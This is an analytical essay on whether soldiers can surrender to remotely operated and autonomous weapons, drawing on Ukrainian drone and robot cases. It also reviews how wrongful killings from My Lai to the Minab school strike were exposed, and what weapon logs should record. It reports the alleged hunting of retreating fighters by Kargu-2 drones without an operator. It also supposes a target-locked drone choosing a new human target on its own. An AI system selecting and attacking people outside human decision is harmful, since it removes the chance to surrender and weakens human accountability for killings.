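Ukraine later made a procedure out of this. Its headquarters for the treatment of prisoners of war runs a scheme called "I Want to Live", through which Russian soldiers can arrange their own surrender by telephone or on the messaging service Telegram. The scheme's instructional video, as Articles of War described it in 2023, explains how to surrender to a drone:

1. The soldier contacts a hotline, which gives him detailed instructions and a meeting place.
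2. When he arrives, he gets in touch again or waits for a quadcopter to appear.
3. He keeps the drone in sight and raises both hands.
4. The operator moves the drone up and down to show that he has understood.
5. The drone flies off in a clear direction, and the soldier follows it until he meets Ukrainian troops, who take him prisoner.

A remote operator therefore recognises and accepts the surrender, and infantry take custody. The operator's job is easier than in battle because he knows someone has arranged to surrender at that place. The telephone call serves much the same purpose as Sparrow's surrender beacon, and has the advantage that most soldiers already know how to use a telephone.

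This would also be the easiest kind of surrender to automate, because the machine would have to detect one agreed gesture at one agreed place, then fly a route at walking pace for the soldier to follow. The walk is the dangerous part, because other Ukrainian drone crews may not know he is surrendering and his own side may shoot him.

It is hard to tell how many people have surrendered in this way. Ukraine's defence ministry had counted 1.2 million inquiries by February 2023, but anyone can send an inquiry. The ministry had published a video of only one such surrender. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, claimed that more than 100 Russians surrendered in the winter of 2026 after encounters with drone units, according to Dagens' *Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukraine's drone forces*.

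"Encounters" describes a surrender made during a drone attack. In March 2026 four Russians crawled or walked about 26 kilometres through a gas pipeline in the Sumy region and set out across open ground. According to the Ukrainian 47th Brigade, its pilots sent strike drones and heavy bombers against them and used smoke to drive them out of the trees. The four came out with their hands up, and the brigade put them on its list for prisoner exchanges. The men had not arranged their surrender in advance, so the pilots had to recognise it while they were attacking.

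### A cardboard sign

The best-documented surrender to ground robots took place in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025. Two infantry attacks by Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade on a Russian position had already failed, with loss of life. The brigade then sent four small remotely controlled vehicles, each carrying about 30 kilograms of explosives. According to the brigade's statement in TAG24's *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots*, the first vehicle blew up the entrance and the Russians took cover inside. A second vehicle stopped at the bunker's entrance, and the men inside then wrote on a piece of cardboard that they wanted to surrender.

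The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald's *Killer robots: Ukraine deploys unmanned weapons in war tactics* adds from the video that an aerial drone dropped a bomb before the first robot went in, and that two soldiers came out and walked to the Ukrainian lines. A pilot several miles behind the front controlled the machines, according to *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, an April 2026 CNN report by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko. The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told CNN that his men had taken the position "without a single shot being fired", although the aerial drone had dropped a bomb.

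Zinkevych called it the first time in history that robots and drones had stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry. CNN found the claim hard to corroborate. The two men still had to walk to soldiers who could hold them.

The second robot matters most for the argument about machines. The law did not require its operator to wait at the entrance. An attacker normally has no duty to invite surrender, and nobody inside had yet offered it. He may have paused to see whether anyone was still alive, or to save an expensive machine. The pause gave two men time to find some cardboard for a sign. Infantrymen who had already lost comrades there would have had much more reason to throw in a grenade.

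This supports Zając's view that an army can take more risks with robots than with soldiers to capture an enemy. It supports autonomous weapons much less, because a person used the extra time to look and then decide what to do. A robot programmed to find the entrance and detonate would have gone in. A robot built to recognise surrender would have had to interpret a handwritten sign above a trench, which is a different problem from detecting raised arms.

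Zinkevych doubts that fully autonomous weapons belong on the battlefield. He asked how anyone could be sure that such a weapon would tell friend from enemy, and said that a human must always make the final decision.

### Three men and a video from the manufacturer

In January 2026 the Ukrainian company DevDroid published a pixelated video of three Russian soldiers leaving a shelter with their hands raised. *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers* (Kohlmaier, 2026) describes how the soldiers, one of them bleeding, walk towards a tracked robot with a machine gun, take off their equipment and lie down on the ground.

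This video closely resembles the opening scene at the trench, but it is weaker evidence than the cardboard sign because nobody has independently verified it and the company that released it makes the robot. Kohlmaier places the scene near Pokrovsk, while Dagens mentions a DevDroid report of three Russians surrendering to one of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots near Lyman, a different part of the front. There may have been two incidents, or one with the wrong place name. It is also unclear whether Ukrainian soldiers were just outside the picture and what happened to the three men afterwards.

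The robot, a Droid TW-7.62, has AI-supported target acquisition and lets an operator work from a safe distance. So software probably pointed out the men and a person decided what to do about them, but the video can't confirm this. From the front, an observer would see the same motionless robot whether an operator had decided to hold fire, the software had recognised the raised hands, or the gun had jammed.

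A larger robot from the same company shows why the difference could matter. Its owners say it guarded a crossroads with a heavy machine gun for about six weeks, needing light maintenance and a recharge every two days. With an operator at the screen, this is an ordinary sentry post. If the software took over, it would control the gun whenever someone came down the road during those weeks, even to surrender.

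### Operation Vivaldi

On 28 September 2026 Ukraine's Third Army Corps announced that it had captured more than 250 Russians during Operation Vivaldi, an offensive in the north of the Donetsk region. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) credited robots dropped behind enemy lines and "Trojan" armoured carriers full of explosives. Readers could easily conclude from this that the men had all surrendered to robots.

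The corps' chief of staff, Petro Horbatenko, gave a different explanation in NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026). He said Ukrainian forces had surrounded the Russians, who had run out of food and water. Some drank their own urine, and units fired on each other over a can of meat. Their commanders told them that they were safely behind their own lines and that the vehicles they could hear were Russian. Whole units eventually surrendered with their officers.

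Robots helped to surround the Russian soldiers. *Operation Vivaldi*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes remotely controlled vehicles that attacked positions with machine guns and grenade launchers before small groups of infantry moved in. In at least one case, bomber drones lowered robots behind the Russian lines. But army footage in Pro TV's *Peste 250 de militari ruși, luați prizonieri în nordul regiunii Donețk* shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding dozens of prisoners in a clearing. Hunger and encirclement also made soldiers surrender in wars long before robots existed. Reuters could not verify the Ukrainian accounts of the fighting, although independent analysts have recorded the ground that Ukraine regained.

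Horbatenko also claimed, though he has an interest in saying so, that Russian forces try to kill their own men when they see them surrendering, and that there would otherwise have been more prisoners.

### Twenty-eight robots

In early November 2026, Russian military channels published footage that they said showed an assault by 28 Ukrainian ground robots near Lyman. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) traces the story to a pro-Russian blogger and a Russian channel. A Ukrainian website that relied on the same material dates the clash to 28 October. Supposedly, eighteen of the robots carried two anti-tank launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosives to detonate on arrival. The Russians say they destroyed the robots with drones. Ukraine's command had not confirmed the assault by 6 November, and nobody outside the two armies knows whether infantry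 took part.

None of these reports mentions anyone surrendering, but they suggest how an operator could miss a surrender. The operator of a ground robot looks through a camera close to the ground and usually needs a second view from a drone overhead to understand the scene. If 28 robots advance together, a defender may raise his hands in front of one whose operator is busy getting it past a ditch. An army short of people will also be tempted to give each operator several robots, which he would then supervise instead of steering.

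| Case | Who was watching | Who decided | Who took custody | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | The drone's crew on a battleship | The crew asked the captain | Helicopter crews, probably days later | U.S. Navy |
| "I Want to Live", since 2022 | A drone operator | The operator, after an arrangement by telephone | Ukrainian soldiers nearby | Ukrainian government |
| Kharkiv region, summer 2025 | A pilot miles away | The pilot or his commander | Ukrainian troops, to whom the two men walked | The brigade, with video |
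| DevDroid video, January 2026 | Probably a remote operator | Unknown | Unknown | The manufacturer |
| Operation Vivaldi, September 2026 | Infantry and drone operators | Officers on both sides | Ukrainian soldiers | Third Army Corps |
| 28 robots, October or November 2026 | Presumably remote operators | No surrender reported | Nobody | Russian military channels |

In every case where the accounts make clear who controlled the machine, a person accepted the surrender remotely, and people collected the prisoners or waited for them. This is good evidence that someone can surrender to a remotely operated weapon, contrary to the advice the Apache crew received in 2007. None of the cases shows an autonomous weapon recognising a surrender.

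They also cannot show how often surrender to a machine succeeds. By April 2026 the company that carried out the Kharkiv assault had used ground robots in more than 100 operations, and only a few of its surrenders have become famous. A brigade has no reason to publish a film of a man dying with his hands up, but it has good reason to publish one of two Russians walking safely into captivity, since the film may persuade others to surrender and Ukraine rewards units for prisoners.

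Soldiers do not always know that a robot is attacking them. Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră* reports, from Ukrainian radio intercepts, that Russians under fire from machine-gun robots in the summer of 2026 told their headquarters about a machine gun without realising that nobody was behind it. One of them ran for a building, and an aerial drone hit him. A soldier who thinks he is fighting men cannot choose a surrender signal that suits a machine.

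### Operators who saw and fired

A remote operator can also use his camera to hunt people. Residents of Kherson, a Ukrainian-held city across the Dnipro from Russian positions, speak of a "human safari". When Articles of War published *The Continuing Autonomous Arms Race* in February 2025, the hunting was still an allegation. Residents also suspected that Russian pilots were practising on civilians.

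In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had systematically attacked civilians with drones in Kherson and along the Dnipro river, killing almost 150 people and injuring hundreds. It classed the killings as murder, a crime against humanity. The pilots had live video of the people they attacked, so the deaths were very hard to explain as mistakes. They also struck ambulances, which kept some of the wounded from getting help.

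The drones in Kherson had a human pilot in the loop with an excellent view, which is what many critics of autonomous weapons ask for. This did not protect the victims, because the pilots wanted to kill them or had orders to. Human control allows someone to hold fire, but these pilots did not. A machine that reliably would not attack civilians would have protected these people better, although the Russian army would have had little reason to use one.

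The commission's findings concern civilians, and how drone pilots treat soldiers who give up is harder to establish. Clips online appear to show small drones hitting men who are wounded or trying to surrender, but a clip of a few seconds seldom shows what the man did just before. Killings at close range are better documented. In February 2025 UN human rights monitors said they had recorded 79 executions of captured Ukrainian soldiers since the end of August 2024, and that Ukrainian forces had executed a wounded Russian. Nine of the Ukrainians killed in autumn 2024 were drone operators whom Russian troops had captured in the Kursk region. Soldiers often hate the pilots who hunt them, as earlier soldiers hated snipers and men with flamethrowers.

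These cases show that people have killed the helpless at close range and from miles away. Rutchick's ladybird experiment suggested that distance makes killing easier, but the cases can't show whether drone pilots in Ukraine spare fewer people than infantry do, because nobody has counted the surrenders either group accepted.

The other side's conduct may matter more than distance. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), by a reporter who has spent time with Ukrainian drone units, describes Russian troops attacking in civilian cars and clothes. Ukraine responded by training its pilots to treat more ambiguous targets as threats. A Ukrainian soldier named Illia told the reporter that his side should answer Russian violations in kind.

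According to the same article, Russia has sent wounded men back into assaults, some on crutches or in wheelchairs, partly to make the defenders reveal their positions. A wounded man who takes part in an attack loses his protection, but he looks much like one who only wants to reach a doctor, and a pilot may have only a minute to tell them apart.

### What happened in Libya

Many people believe that a machine has already hunted down humans on its own, and they usually mean the Kargu-2 in Libya. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives onto its target. In 2020, forces allied with the government in Tripoli drove back the army of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down the army's supply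 convoys and retreating fighters. The panel added that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or describe a particular attack that one had made without an operator, though newspapers around the world took its account to describe the first killing by an autonomous weapon. It said how the weapons were programmed, which does not establish how anyone used them on a given day. The drone can also dive under a pilot's control, and the manufacturer's chief executive later said that it attacks only when an operator presses the button. He would have an interest in saying so, but the panel published no flight logs or witness statements that would settle the matter.

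The panel may still have been right, and if so, the case is worrying because the targets were fleeing in disorder. Retreating soldiers remain lawful targets, but some are likely to throw away their weapons and surrender, and nobody has reported that the Kargu-2 can recognise this.

### The last few hundred metres

Some more ordinary Ukrainian and Russian drones also finish an attack without an operator. The pilot flies towards a target, marks it on screen and lets the software steer the drone into it, even if jamming or a hill cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this target lock or terminal guidance. One Ukrainian pilot told Articles of War that a pilot must first identify the target, then let the software strike it where technical limits prevent a manual strike. Russian developers describe their systems similarly. By one estimate, adding AI raised the share of Ukrainian first-person-view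 drones that hit their targets from 30–50% to around 80%.

These drones are not fully autonomous weapons, because a person has approved the target, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost. How much this matters depends on how far the drone still has to fly. In an invented example, a drone flying at 20 metres a second locks onto a soldier 400 metres away and will reach him in 20 seconds. He needs five seconds to drop his rifle and raise his hands, and a pilot with a working link needs two more to notice and turn the drone away.

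With a pilot in control, the soldier can save himself if he starts to surrender in the first 13 seconds. If the link is gone and the software ignores gestures, surrendering cannot save him. From two kilometres, the flight would take 100 seconds, and he would lose 93 seconds in which he could have surrendered.

As with Sparrow's torpedo, a pilot who locked the drone onto an armed soldier showing no sign of surrender has probably done nothing unlawful. But after the lock he can no longer call off the attack, which he could do with a drone he steered to the end. This removes both the soldier's chance to surrender and the pilot's chance to show the mercy that Leveringhaus values.

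What the software does when it loses sight of the target matters even more. If the soldier runs behind a wall and the drone drops to the ground or blows up harmlessly, the pilot still decides who is attacked, but if the drone looks for another person of the same shape, it has selected its own target. That person might be the soldier's comrade, who put his hands up a minute ago. Even the first lock can be crude. Illia, who was enthusiastic about automated guidance, said he had seen it lock onto a vehicle whether or not it was civilian.

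Engineers could reduce the loss by training the software to break off an attack when it detects raised hands, though any such software will make errors. A simpler answer to jamming is the fibre-optic drone, which both armies fly. It trails a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video without radio, so jamming doesn't affect it. Unlike target lock, the cable lets the pilot watch the man he is attacking and turn the drone away until the last moment.

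### How common such drones are

No army seems to have published a reliable count of drones that choose their own targets. Claims that they are in use go back at least to 2023, when Ukraine said it was using some without human oversight. In 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on radio warfare, said Russia was using exploding drones that found and struck targets without an operator, and AI Frontiers reported that these did not distinguish military targets from civilian ones. The activists at the Geneva talks in 2026 had no reason to play down the danger, but they still thought such weapons had not appeared in large numbers.

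The best recent evidence is indirect and comes from Operation Vivaldi. The Third Army Corps says that its jamming formed a "protective dome" that knocked out Russian drones over the battlefield. If so, most of those drones could not find their targets without a link. The Ukrainians also steered many of their own strike drones through Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite service. After abrupt restrictions on their use of it in October, Kyiv worried about relying so much on a service with no real alternative. It would have had less to fear if its drones had mostly acted on their own. This part of the front had fewer drones than some others, so the fighting there may not be typical.

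This evidence counts against the idea that drones which search for people by themselves were common on either side in the autumn of 2026. It is much weaker evidence about how common target lock was. A drone with target lock still needs its link for most of the flight, so jamming or a satellite failure can stop it if the link is lost early enough. Thousands of drones could have been flying their last few hundred metres on their own, and nobody outside the two armies would have been able to tell.

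## How wrongful killings came to light, and who was punished

Armies seldom announce their own wrongful killings, so outsiders usually learn of one when somebody talks or a record contradicts the official account. Critics of autonomous weapons fear that replacing soldiers will remove the people who might talk, while defenders reply that the machines will leave better records. The My Lai massacre, the best-known American massacre of the Vietnam War, shows that soldiers can reveal a great deal, though most of them may keep quiet for a long time.

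### My Lai

On the morning of 16 March 1968, an American infantry company landed by helicopter beside the hamlet of My Lai. It expected to fight a Viet Cong battalion but met no resistance. Over the next two and a half hours, its men shot old men, women and children, including a group of 70 or 80 they had rounded up and taken to a ditch. Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report* gives the findings of the Army inquiry that Lieutenant General William Peers later led. It puts the dead in the hamlet at 175 to 200 or more, counting only deaths that American witnesses described. Army criminal investigators thought the total for the whole village might exceed 400, and the Vietnamese government lists 504.

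Hugh Thompson, a 24-year-old helicopter pilot, saw the killing from the air. He dropped smoke to mark wounded civilians so that soldiers would treat them, but the soldiers walked up to the first one, a girl, and shot her. He then landed near the ditch, where troops were approaching a bunker full of women and children. A lieutenant told him the only way to get them out was with a hand grenade. Thompson ordered his gunners to fire on the Americans if they came any closer, and had the villagers flown to safety. His crew also pulled a living boy from under the bodies in the ditch.

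Before noon he reported what he had seen, and other airmen confirmed it. His commander, Major Frederic Watke, told Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, the officer in charge of the operation. Barker said later that day that he could find nothing to support the story. Watke thought Barker was lying but told nobody else until ten that night. Meanwhile the brigade commander, Colonel Oran Henderson, had ordered troops back to count the dead, but the division commander, Major General Samuel Koster, cancelled the order.

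Koster then had Henderson investigate. Henderson gathered 30 or 40 of the soldiers, praised them, and asked them as a group whether they had seen any atrocities. He wrote in his report that artillery and crossfire had accidentally killed 20 civilians, and he did not mention Thompson.

Other official records were also false. Someone at brigade headquarters altered a report of 69 enemy dead, attributing the deaths to artillery and moving them 600 metres from where the company had reported them. Barker described a hard-fought battle. But by 11 April the Vietnamese district chief had passed on an allegation that Americans had killed more than 400 people in one hamlet and 90 in another. Henderson dismissed it as enemy propaganda.

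The cover-up of the My Lai killings held for a year. Ronald Ridenhour, a soldier who had not been there but kept meeting men who had, brought it to an end. Friends told him to forget the matter, but in March 1969 he wrote to the president, 23 members of Congress and several senior officials. His letter, which Digital History reproduces, recounts what five of the men told him. One of them, Michael Bernhardt, had refused to take part, and his captain had warned him on the evening of the killings not to write to his congressman. According to Time's *My Lai*, Ridenhour was shocked that nobody else had written.

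The Army gave the letter to Colonel William Wilson, who describes his search for witnesses in American Heritage's *I Had Prayed to God That This Thing Was Fiction…* (2024). He wore his Purple Heart to the interviews, and several men said they might otherwise have given him different information. He most wanted to interview Paul Meadlo, who had lost a foot to a mine the day after the massacre and gone home. Wilson knew that soldiers who stay together gradually settle on a shared version of events, and Meadlo had left before that could happen.

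Wilson and Meadlo met in an Indiana motel in July. Meadlo wept as he described how Lieutenant William Calley had ordered him to shoot a group of about 80 villagers. Wilson stopped him to warn him that a court could use his words against him. Meadlo said, "I don't care," and repeated his confession.

Ronald Haeberle, an Army photographer, carried two cameras that day. Good Morning America reported that he kept the colour film from his own camera instead of handing it in. The Cleveland *Plain Dealer* published the pictures in November 1969. They showed victims just before and after death, but nobody firing. Forty years later he told the same newspaper that he had destroyed the photographs of soldiers shooting because he would not point a finger at individuals (Theiss, 2009, *My Lai photographer Ron Haeberle admits he destroyed pictures of soldiers*). A robot would not destroy its recordings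 to protect friends, but the officer who keeps them might.

Peers began his inquiry that November. Six officers in key positions refused to testify, others lied, and important documents had disappeared from the files. He still established that people at every level from company to division had withheld information. The Army had his report by March 1970 but did not release it until November 1974, according to The Nation (2018).

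Very little punishment followed. The New Georgia Encyclopedia's *William Calley Jr. and the My Lai Massacre* says the Army charged 25 officers and men over the killings or the cover-up. *Calley found guilty of My Lai murders* puts the number at 14, apparently counting only people whom Peers had listed as knowing about the massacre. Both say that courts-martial convicted only Calley. He received a life sentence for murdering 22 civilians, but the authorities cut it to 20 years and then to 10, and he served about three years, mostly under house arrest.

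*My Lai and Military Justice* notes that Henderson was the only officer to be tried over the cover-up, and that a court-martial acquitted him. Koster lost a general's star and a medal. Time's *A Star Is Lost* reports complaints from fellow officers that Koster had merely followed the Army's old practice of protecting his men.

A few witnesses, out of the many people who knew, were therefore enough to establish the facts when the Army's own records were false. An army that replaces a company with a few operators of autonomous weapons loses potential whistleblowers, even if the operators are just as honest. Suppose, for illustration, that each witness to a crime has a 1% chance of speaking out, independently of the others. The chance that at least one speaks is 63% with 100 witnesses, but 3% with a drone crew of three. Real soldiers influence one another, so the true figures would differ.

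### The Vincennes and the Patriots

It was public knowledge that the American cruiser *Vincennes* had shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the reason was disputed. Sailors said that the aircraft had been descending towards them at the speed of a fighter. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, investigators found from magnetic tapes of the ship's radar and weapons computer signals that the airliner had climbed steadily on an almost constant heading, transmitting its identification code throughout. Data from another American warship, the *Sides*, matched these findings.

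This is good evidence for the view that machines will keep better records. The sailors may have been sincere, but they were wrong. Without the tapes, investigators would have had to weigh the sailors' testimony against that of other witnesses, who could not include the people killed on the airliner.

The inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, attributed the disaster to the crew's misinterpretation of data from the Aegis system, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* suggests that this relieved senior naval officers, who had feared for Aegis's reputation. The radar had broken down a month before the disaster, although sailors had repaired it by 6 June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster*. This does not make the finding wrong, but the Navy had a large stake in the reputation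 of the weapon it was investigating.

The crew escaped punishment. A memorandum attached to Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) withdrew an administrative censure, and the ship's captain later received a medal for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Despite the tapes, the public account of where the ship had been went uncorrected until 1992, when Admiral William Crowe, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1988, conceded on American television that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters.

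On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot missile battery killed the two-man crew of a British Tornado after the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. On 2 April, Patriots killed an American Navy pilot, Nathan White. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed and that the battery lacked the communications to check with other units. It also found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and had learned in training to trust the system. Neither accident led to a criminal trial.

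In both cases, unusually, the governments that wanted to know what had happened had access to the battery's crew and equipment, because the victims belonged to the American forces or to a close ally. If a robot shot an enemy soldier who was surrendering, the soldier's government would have little hope of getting the robot's data.

### Kunduz and Kabul

On 3 October 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and killed 42 people. MSF had given the military the hospital's coordinates, and its staff telephoned and texted officers during the attack. MSF published its log of those calls.

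The military's investigation, released with redactions in April 2016, described a series of errors. The crew had taken off without a full briefing. An electronics fault prevented the aircraft from sending video or messages. The target coordinates pointed to an open field, so the crew looked for a nearby building that matched the description and chose the hospital. Sixteen people received administrative penalties, such as reprimands or removal from command. The military brought no criminal charges and said that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. MSF asked for an independent international inquiry and never got one.

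Kunduz had many surviving witnesses. For the attack in Kabul on 29 August 2021, the Americans had hours of video, because they had followed a white car by drone all day. They believed that its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was preparing a bombing. Their missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, called the attack a "righteous strike".

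*New York Times* reporters visited the family and obtained security-camera footage from the aid organisation where Ahmadi worked. It showed him filling water containers, which the drone's crew had probably mistaken for explosives. The Pentagon admitted its mistake a week after the newspaper published this. An Air Force general who reviewed the drone's video found that a child was visible two minutes before the launch. He blamed errors of interpretation and communication, and found no breach of the law. In December the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, decided not to punish anyone. The newspaper obtained the military's video the following month, after suing for it.

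The military therefore had a far longer recording than the reporters, but still misunderstood it. A second recording, which the military did not control, corrected the error. An army that relied only on its robots' logs would not have that check, especially if the same software that misread a scene also produced the summary that investigators read.

### Approving what software proposes

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine* and on the Hebrew site Local Call. They described Lavender, software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The officers also said the army approved the use of the lists knowing that a sample check had found about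 10% of the system's identifications to be wrong.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The six officers who described its use are anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the data they described. Logs could settle much of the dispute, because software can easily record when an officer opened a file, what he looked at and when he approved the target. If the army has such records, publishing just the distribution of review times would test the 20-second claim without identifying anyone. No one is known to have been punished over the use of Lavender.

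Investigators have more evidence about the school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two American Tomahawk missiles hit it on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen current and former American officials, all anonymous. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the US military's main targeting database still listed the site as a compound. Intelligence analysts had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database.

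The evidence that AI contributed is weaker than NDTV's headline implies. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated intelligence, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the Pentagon has not released its full investigation and that available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. Misplaced trust in the software is a plausible contributing cause, alongside the rush to finalise targets and cuts to staff who work on protecting civilians.

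A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in two strikes, one of them in Minab. The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and no one is known to have been punished.

| Case | What brought out the facts | Evidence that survived | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Lai, 1968 | A soldier's letter | Testimony and photographs; many official records were false | One murder conviction; demotions |
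| *Vincennes*, 1988 | The loss of an airliner | Computer tapes | None; a censure withdrawn |
| Patriots, 2003 | The loss of friendly aircraft | The crews' accounts and technical evidence | No criminal trial |
| Kunduz, 2015 | Hospital staff | Call logs and survivors' accounts | 16 administrative penalties |
| Kabul, 2021 | Relatives and reporters | Drone video and an office security camera | None |
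| Lavender, 2024 | Six anonymous officers | Their testimony | None known |
| Minab, 2026 | The destroyed school, then anonymous officials | Satellite images and a misfiled warning | None known |

In the later cases, better technical evidence did not bring more convictions, mainly because most of these killings were mistakes, according to official accounts, and liability for war crimes mostly requires intent. Logs that could be used to prove murder can also prove that a killing was an accident.

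### What a log would have to contain

If a robot shot six men who had put up their hands, an investigator would want at least these records:

- the raw video and other sensor data, beginning well before the first shot and continuing after the last;
- the exact version of the software, and the score it gave each man for surrender;
- the settings in force, including the threshold for that score, and who chose them;
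- the orders that set the robot's area, hours and targets, with the names of those who gave them;
- what the operator's screen displayed, what he did, and whether the radio link was working.

The raw data matter because the robot's description may be wrong. If the software classified a man with raised hands as an armed attacker, a log of classifications alone would show only "armed attacker". The other entries help establish which person made the decision that led to the deaths.

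With a complete log, engineers could also feed the recorded images through the same version of the software and see whether it fired again. They could then change one detail at a time, such as removing the hoods from the men's winter smocks, to find out what had caused the error. No inquiry can test a soldier this way. Meadlo could explain why he fired, but nobody could repeat that morning without Calley to see whether he would still have done it.

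Four hours of video at five megabits a second takes up nine gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Getting the data back is harder. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its recorder, so investigators would have only what it had transmitted. The log is therefore most likely to be lost under jamming, which is also when armies most want autonomy.

There is a partial technical remedy for tampering. Software can calculate a short code, called a hash, from each log entry together with the code of the entry before it:

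*h*(*n*) = H(entry *n*, *h*(*n* − 1)).

If someone later alters an entry in the robot's log, that entry's code changes, and so does every code after it. Each day, an army could send the latest code to a judge or an inspector outside the chain of command. The recipient could not learn the robot's movements or weaknesses from the code, but could use it to detect any later change to the entries it covers. The code would not prove that the camera was working or restore a deleted entry, and someone could still withhold the log.

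### Who controls the files

A British public inquiry shows how much this last weakness matters. Since 2023 it has been examining claims that the SAS, an army special forces regiment, executed 80 or more unarmed Afghans, including children and detainees, between 2010 and 2013. Former members of the regiment call the inquiry a witch-hunt. TimesLIVE's *UK’s SAS killings inquiry hits snag with 97-million new documents* (2026) reports that the inquiry has produced no findings after nearly four years.

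In April 2011 an officer at special forces headquarters received a statistical analysis of the army's own data on night raids, which showed far more enemies killed than weapons found. HeadTopics' *Senior SAS Officer Altered Report on Suspicious Afghan Raid Deaths, Inquiry Hears* reports that he deleted its concluding statement that "we are getting some things wrong right now" before passing it on. He told the inquiry that the analysis needed balance and that the data contained no evidence of illegal activity. He also said that officers routinely copied and pasted their raid reports from one night to the next.

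The same comparison would have cast doubt on My Lai. Henderson told Thompson that the operation had killed 128 Viet Cong, but Bernhardt saw three captured weapons. An army with autonomous weapons could make this check automatically by counting how many of the people its robots had killed were visibly armed. The test would be crude, because an unarmed fighter can be a lawful target, but reviewers could use it to decide which recordings to watch first.

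Other evidence in the British case went missing or came late. According to British press reports, staff deleted an unknown quantity of data from a special forces server in 2016, before military police could copy it. In October 2026 a military police investigator accused senior officers of obstructing the murder investigation and preventing the examination of key evidence (Overton, 2026, *Military police investigator accuses senior officers of obstructing SAS murder inquiry*). A month earlier the Ministry of Defence had told the inquiry about 97 million files it had previously treated as out of scope. The ministry called this a "regrettable failure" (Overton, 2026, *MoD admits ‘regrettable failure’ after 97 million files found*).

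The ministry thinks only about 1,200 of the files may be relevant, according to The Week's *SAS war crimes inquiry faces another setback*. That is roughly one in 80,000. Reading every file would take one person 184 years at a minute each, without stopping, so the inquiry has to rely on searches and on the ministry's judgement. Lawyers in the case now expect a report in 2028. Fleets of robots that recorded everything would produce far more data, and an army could hide evidence of a killing in it without deleting anything.

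Defenders can fairly answer that soldiers wrote these records. A robot would not paste yesterday's report into today's, and an automatic log would have shown whether a dead man had been holding a rifle. Better recording would have helped the British inquiry a good deal. But the people who deleted the sentence, cleared the server and overlooked the files were all at headquarters, and headquarters staff could still delete or overlook logs if robots replaced the raiding troops. To make the logs useful as evidence against an army, a state would have to give copies to an outside body, or allow courts to draw conclusions against an army whose log is missing. Armies will resist sharing copies because an enemy could use a log to learn how to deceive the weapon.

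### What the log leaves out

Calley's first instruction to Meadlo about the villagers was, "You know what I want to do with them." Nobody wrote that down, and investigators learned of it only because Meadlo remembered it. A robot cannot act on such a hint unless someone turns it into a command or a setting, so its log might preserve more of the order than the Army's files did. If an officer switched off the surrender recogniser at 06:40, the log would record that, but a court would need testimony to learn whether he did it out of revenge, on a superior's spoken order, or because the recogniser kept stopping the robot for no reason.

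Some of the men at My Lai also refused. Ronald Grzesik, one of Calley's team leaders, twice rejected an order to finish off the people in the ditch. Another soldier manned the machine gun, stopped before everyone was dead and would not start again. Their refusals saved few people, if any, but became evidence that the men understood the orders were wrong, which made it harder for the others to claim that nobody could have known. A log can record an operator's refusal if he presses a button to stop an autonomous weapon's attack, but there is no refusal to record if no operator is watching.

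Remorse led Meadlo to confess even after Wilson warned him of the consequences. A machine could produce an equally accurate account of the shooting, which might be more useful to a prosecutor. But relatives who want someone to admit having done wrong would find it a strange substitute for a confession. That admission would have to come from an officer or a minister who was probably not at the scene.

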